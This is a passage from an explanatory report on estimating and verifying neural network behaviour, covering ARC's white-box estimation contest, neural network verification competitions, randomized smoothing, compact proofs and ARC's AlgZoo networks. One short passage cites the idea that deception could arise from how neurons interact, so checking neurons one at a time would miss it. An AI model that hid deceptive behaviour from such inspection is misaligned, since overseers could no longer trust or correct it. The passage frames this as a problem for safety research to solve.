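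According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) is a participant's survey of the published methods, made with the help of a language model. It describes several strong entries that replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions, made up of 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two directions from different groups meet at an angle of about 86 or 94 degrees, so no part of the space is sampled much more heavily than another.

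In one team's comparison, independent random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of a design of this type. Another participant proved that, for an idealised infinitely wide network, no fixed set of the same size with positive weights can improve on the full design by more than about 0.02%. Further progress therefore has to come from arithmetic that takes less compute or from adapting the method to the particular network. Many of the sampling entries already did some of this, so they didn't treat the network as a black box. For instance, they used a small trial run to find neurons that almost never became active, then left them out of the main calculation.

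Purely mechanistic entries did worse. One team reduced the squared error of Wu and colleagues' third-order method by 77%, but the error was still about eight times that of evenly spread inputs on the same networks. The team got better results by combining the approaches. It calculated the averages at layer 9 mechanistically, compared them with the averages from its evenly spread inputs, and used the difference to correct the final estimate, which reduced the final squared error by 17.6%.

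jamesrahenry also compared a simple mechanistic calculation with plain sampling across several widths and depths. With 12 layers, the mechanistic one won at every width. At the contest's width of 256 and depth of 32, the two were about equal. The depth at which sampling caught up rose from below 24 layers at a width of 64 to at least 48 at a width of 1,024. This fits the finding of Wu and colleagues that width helps and depth hurts. But the comparison gave sampling only about two runs for each neuron in a layer, or 512 runs at a width of 256. With the contest's budget of 65,000 runs, sampling's error would fall much further, while the simple calculation would give the same answer as before.

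These findings come from published methods, which *A technique census of Phase 1*, the forum post where the survey first appeared, describes as a heavily selected sample. One participant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had scored better than their own, nearly all without a public description. A rescoring at the end of Phase 1 removed the two best entries from the public ranking, and the entry that then led had no published explanation. The public scores also cover only 50 networks. According to a reply in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the organisers also ran every submission on 50 private networks to see whether it did better on the public ones.

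For Phase 2, which closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to help methods based on cumulants. The budget again allowed about 65,000 runs. The main prizes depend on accuracy over networks that the participants have not seen. A separate prize goes to the method that most improves the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) understanding of the problem. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling or on fine-tuned constants.

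Phase 1 is evidence that mechanistic methods do not currently do better than sampling on deep random networks. It is weaker evidence about ARC's longer-term hope, because the contest measures ordinary averages, which are the easiest case for sampling, and neither phase involves estimating the probability of a rare event.

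## Whether either method reaches trained and larger networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved their theorem for networks with random weights, and Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs for a model with a single layer. The networks people use are trained and can have billions of weights. Automated verifiers can handle trained networks with more than a hundred million weights, but they prove much narrower properties than a bound on overall accuracy.

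### What automated verifiers prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round of the annual contest between these tools. Its main track had 3,373 problems, most of them about local robustness, meaning whether small changes to a single image or sentence can change the network's answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

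The best tools combine bound propagation with case-splitting. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs ReLU(x), another outputs ReLU(−x), and the network adds the two. Bound propagation carries the range of possible values through each step. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so this method bounds the sum at 2. But the true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together. Case-splitting proves the tighter bound by treating x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. In each case, one neuron outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.

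Strong tools use straight lines as limits, as well as fixed numbers. On this range, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The two limits add up to 1 because the x's cancel, so this method doesn't need to split. Larger networks usually need both straight-line limits and splitting. Each neuron that could be active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons allow up to 10¹⁵ cases. A tool avoids most of them by splitting the most important neurons first and dropping a case once its bound is good enough.

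| Problem set | Parameters | What one problem covers | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around the paraphrases of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
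| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values of one image | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every problem for VGG16, the largest network, but only 61.5% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. In some of the VGG16 problems, only one pixel can change. Transformers contain operations such as softmax that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the people who proposed the transformer problems had removed the images that a simple method could verify.

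The sentence classifiers show how far this is from verifying a language model. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools check only the small network that classifies those numbers. Even then, the winner found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 problems.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, although it came tenth overall. This result could be a real advance or a mistake. The contest accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the people who proposed these problems had removed most of the images for which counterexamples were easy to find. They warn that the remaining problems may fail to expose unsound tools as a result. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the main track.

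Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to provide a checkable proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists. Until then, people have to trust thousands of lines of verification code instead of the short proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind. Many of the tools also reason about exact arithmetic, so they have the same rounding problem as the compact proofs.

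Researchers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it usually becomes less accurate. For one problem set, Kaulen trained classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One classifier labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the tool α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label stayed correct under any change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but the tool could certify only 60.3%, partly because it ran out of time on 14.3%. When changes of up to 8 steps were allowed, the first design labelled 57.2% correctly and the tool certified 35.5%.

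These certified accuracies rely on both proof and sampling. Each proof covers every small change to one test image, but no proof covers images outside the test set. To extend the 66.0% to new photographs, we have to treat the 10,000 test images as a random sample, which gives a typical error of about half a percentage point.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing reaches larger networks by accepting a small chance that the certificate is wrong. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common label as the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies get that label, a theorem guarantees that the majority answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

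R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p must be above one half. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies, and R is the straight-line distance between the two images, treating each pixel value as a coordinate.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. Suppose 10,000 copies all get the same label. By the same reasoning as the 3/N rule, p is at least 99.93% with 99.9% confidence. That gives R = 3.2σ, or 0.8 if σ is 0.25 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of this size is fairly small for a large image. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, it moves each one by about half a brightness step.

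The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size or design. Like Filan's suggestion of checking random entries in the max-of-4 model's noise, it uses randomness supplied by the tester and requires no assumption about the weights. But the certificate applies to the majority vote, so people have to deploy the vote, which means running the network many times per image. The certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, as most of the contest's proofs do.

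Some researchers use verification to check explanations of a network as well as its outputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with an attention pattern observed on one input, such as which words receive the most attention, and prove limits on how much it can change when the input changes slightly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a related method that finds a small part of a network and proves that it agrees with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. The paper adds that this method and compact proofs currently work only on small models.

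### Compact proofs for networks with neurons

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the compact-proof method to a model with an MLP layer of 512 neurons. The model adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It is right on all 3,481 possible pairs.

Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that together they approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron has its own angle and acts like one thin rectangle, with its height given by the curve at that angle and its width by the neuron's weights. Leaving out a factor that is the same for every possible answer, the exact area is

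⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k sets the frequency of the wave. This is largest when c is the right answer. The model uses four main frequencies, with a separate group of neurons for each.

The researchers could then put an upper limit on the error without running the neurons on every pair. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2d. Adding these differences over all the rectangles takes work proportional to the number of neurons. Depending on the frequency, the upper limits were 48% to 70% of the typical size of the area, while the actual errors were only 3% to 5%.

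The bound is 11 to 16 times too large because it assumes that every error has the same sign. A rectangle that is too tall on one side of its angle is often too short on the other, and the two errors mostly cancel. Yip and colleagues know this but have no quick way to calculate how much cancels. They also bound only the error in the neurons' output, which is a step towards a bound on accuracy.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on accuracy. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The 120 possible rearrangements make 14,400 input pairs, and every network was right on all of them.

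Their proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network treats all rearrangements alike, so a single run shows how far the right answer leads on every input. The proof then puts an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right.

The proof certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but almost no accuracy for roughly half, and the average bound was 50.4%. It took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The time saved should grow with the number of rearrangements, because the computation required grows with the square of that number for the proof and with its cube for brute force.

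The researchers inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many departed from the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons it required. Here the loose bounds reflected real gaps in understanding, which supports Gross's view of what they measure. But the researchers also tried to prove bounds from an earlier explanation by other authors and got 0% for all 100 networks, although that explanation contains true observations about the neurons. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is only weak evidence against it.

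Someone had to write each of these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, sets out a way to generate proofs automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of a few features. The same procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes.

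So far the procedure gives no useful bound on a whole language model, even one with only 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. If the description of one layer is wrong by at most ε, and the next layer can stretch differences by a factor of K, the error after that layer can be as large as

K · ε + (new error from that layer)

If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 1, the error bound grows from 1 to 3, 7 and 15 over four layers. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron, because the proof treats the strongest one as if it acted alone. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total input to a neuron. The researchers trained crosscoders that raised this to 80%, which made the crosscoders' descriptions about 20% less accurate. The researchers get useful bounds for individual MLP layers, so the main problem is combining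 the layers.

### What AI-written proofs change

The compact proofs date from 2024, when people had to find and write such proofs mostly without AI. AI systems have since helped prove major theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Such help removes much of the human labour that limited the method. An AI could study each new network, suggest an explanation, use it to prove a bound and translate the proof into Lean for a computer to check.

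AI is already good at writing verification tools. Two researchers spent two months using the coding agent Claude Code to build vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 contest. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties.

Better AI makes proofs easier to find, but it can't shorten the shortest proof of a given statement. If the only way to prove something about a max-of-20 model were to run it on every input, the proof would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations however capable the AI was. But nobody knows how short the best proofs about trained networks are. The bounds proved by Gross and colleagues and their successors show only what a few researchers could manage by hand. A proof that is far too long for people to read can still be practical, because a computer can check it.

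Complexity theory doesn't settle whether trained networks have short proofs of robustness. A false claim of robustness always has a short counterexample, but a true claim has no equally obvious short proof. If every true claim did have one, NP would equal coNP, which most experts doubt. So some robust networks probably have no short proof of robustness. The networks people train may not be among them, especially if people train them to be easy to verify.

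AI is likely to help most where a short proof exists but nobody has had the time or skill to find it. The modular addition model may be such a case, because its errors cancel in a regular way. AI would help less with noise that is harmless for no particular reason, since there may be no short proof that it is harmless. Improved proofs over the next few years should show which case is more common.

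### AlgZoo

Heuristic explanations have so far not reached larger trained networks, even though they don't have to prove that noise is harmless. In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also worked hard to understand one with 432 parameters, without success.

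Under ARC's surprise accounting, someone fully understands a network if the total surprise is no more than the amount of optimisation used to select it. ARC closely studied three networks whose task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The networks read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each.

The smallest of the three has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC showed that the possible inputs divide into six wedge-shaped regions. In each region, the difference between the network's two output scores is

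a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct one of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, they have to be almost equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2,048. The small mismatch produces thin slivers where the network is wrong, and their area gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000.

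This explanation uses about 40 bits and leaves hardly any surprise: 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-matches. ARC thinks training plausibly did about 40 bits of optimisation, because it probably had to adjust the near-matches that precisely. The estimate takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

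The network with 32 parameters takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries to check several at once. The resulting estimate does about as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, but ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network.

The third network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what part of it does. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. If their values are 5 and 0 and the next number is 7, they become 5 and 2. Their sum is the new maximum, and the second value is how much it rose. If the number after that is 3, they become 7 and 0.

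ARC explained three more neurons. One measures how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. The other two do the same, but each ignores one earlier number when finding the largest. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to design a network with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that don't fit the pattern, and ARC has no good way to handle the errors in its approximations. It has not turned what it knows into a good estimate of the 95.3%.

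Sampling can measure this network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points using 10,000 runs. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the total is about 29 million, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly. ARC says that matching sampling on this network or most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major research breakthrough.

Here too, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how good an estimate will be. Wu's max-of-10 model has about 20 times as many parameters as the AlgZoo network, but his estimate for it was good. His model has a single layer, so errors have little chance to build up. The AlgZoo network uses the same neurons ten times in a row, and each step depends on the one before, so errors can build up.

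After ARC published the networks, readers tried to explain the one with 432 parameters. One reader found that four of the neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network is always right when every input except the two largest is set to zero. This reader also described the neurons' values as tracing a spiral over time, with the angle recording a number's position. The reader could combine many of the steps into a single matrix for a given order and spacing of the two largest numbers.

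Setting the other inputs to zero shows where the network's mistakes come from. An explanation that covers only the two largest numbers would predict 100% accuracy and miss every failure. Getting 95.3% requires estimating how often the eight smaller numbers interfere. ARC asked whether the reader could turn the description into an estimate by deducing the relevant correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader thought this was getting close, but hadn't yet produced such an estimate.

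In October 2026, the interpretability researchers Nick Cammarata and Neel Nanda disagreed about how well people can understand networks. Cammarata claimed that most neurons are readable, and Nanda replied that readable parts do not give a complete picture. Both could be right, but Nanda's point matters more for guarantees. People who studied a tiny network from AlgZoo understood many of its parts but still couldn't say how often it would fail. ARC's Michael Winer similarly argues, in his account of ARC's research, that no single neuron can be deceptive, so checking neurons one at a time would miss deception that depends on how they interact. He therefore wants to break a network into simple parts that can't work together in a harmful way.

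### From random weights to trained ones

A mechanistic estimate for a random network can assume that the weights are independent, but this assumption fails once the network is trained. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, each with an output variance of 1, and the outputs of every pair have a correlation of 0.1. The final layer adds or subtracts each output. If the signs are random, the correlations cancel on average and the total has a variance of about 100. But if all 100 neurons help to predict the same thing, training may give them all the same sign. The variance is then 100 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 1,090, almost eleven times as large.

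An estimator can fix this example by reading the signs and adding up the correlations for all 4,950 pairs. Doing the same through many layers is much harder, since the number of relevant relationships grows quickly. ARC has made partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer.

The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle is meant to handle trained networks by having a program build the explanation during training. Each training step changes the weights because the change reduces the error on some examples, and the program can record this reason before later steps obscure it. The final explanation would list the relationships that training created, and the estimator would treat everything else as random.

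Winer suggests that trained weights may be typical of some distribution other than the one they started from. The max-of-4 model may illustrate what he means. Its QK table would be extremely unlikely if all its entries were independent random numbers, but it looks quite ordinary as the sum of one strong pattern (larger numbers get higher scores) and some random noise. Once the explanation supplies the pattern, the estimator can treat the rest as random again.

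Nobody knows whether large networks divide so neatly. Winer calls this part of the research half-baked, and the 432-parameter network is a reason for doubt, because 11 of its 16 neurons don't fit any pattern ARC has found. Larger networks could be easier in one respect, since random errors tend to average out over many neurons, as they did for Wu, Lecomte and colleagues. But larger networks could also contain more structure that nobody has noticed.

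### Inputs from the real world

Even a perfect method for trained weights would need a description of the inputs, whether it produced proofs or estimates. The toy tasks define their input distributions exactly, but nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot.

The crosscoder researchers avoid the problem by aiming for a proof about the training data, so the property is an average over a fixed list of examples. Running the network once on the whole list gives that average exactly, so a compact proof is useful only if checking it takes less computation than that. The proof also doesn't cover new inputs unless we assume they resemble the training data.

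Winer illustrates ARC's plan to learn about the inputs from samples with a simple case: inputs that follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown average. Suppose the variance is 1, the true average is 0, and a network fails whenever its input is above 3. The true failure rate is then 0.135%. Running the network on 1,000 inputs and counting the failures gives a typical error of 0.116 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Using the same 1,000 inputs to estimate the average, and then calculating how much of the bell curve is above 3, gives a typical error of only 0.014 points.

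The second method is better because it uses every input, not just the one or two that cause a failure. But it assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve. If extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve predicts, the estimate will be too low no matter how many samples it uses. Real text is far more complicated than a bell curve, and rare failures depend on the unusual inputs that are hardest to model.

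Matolcsi's objection about facts such as "Obama" following "Barack", which Hilton largely accepted, becomes a practical problem here. A language model's accuracy depends on an enormous number of regularities in the world, and an estimator that reasons about the model needs some account of them. With samples from the world, as Winer proposes, the estimator doesn't have to explain why the regularities hold, but it still needs a good enough model of the data to work out what happens in cases the samples don't include.

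Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on this, although he now sees it as a series of well-defined technical questions. He is less optimistic about another requirement, a precise mathematical definition of which outputs are good or bad. The definition specifies what the estimator has to estimate, so ARC needs one even if it is far too slow to use in practice. He considers this definition the most neglected part of ARC's plan.
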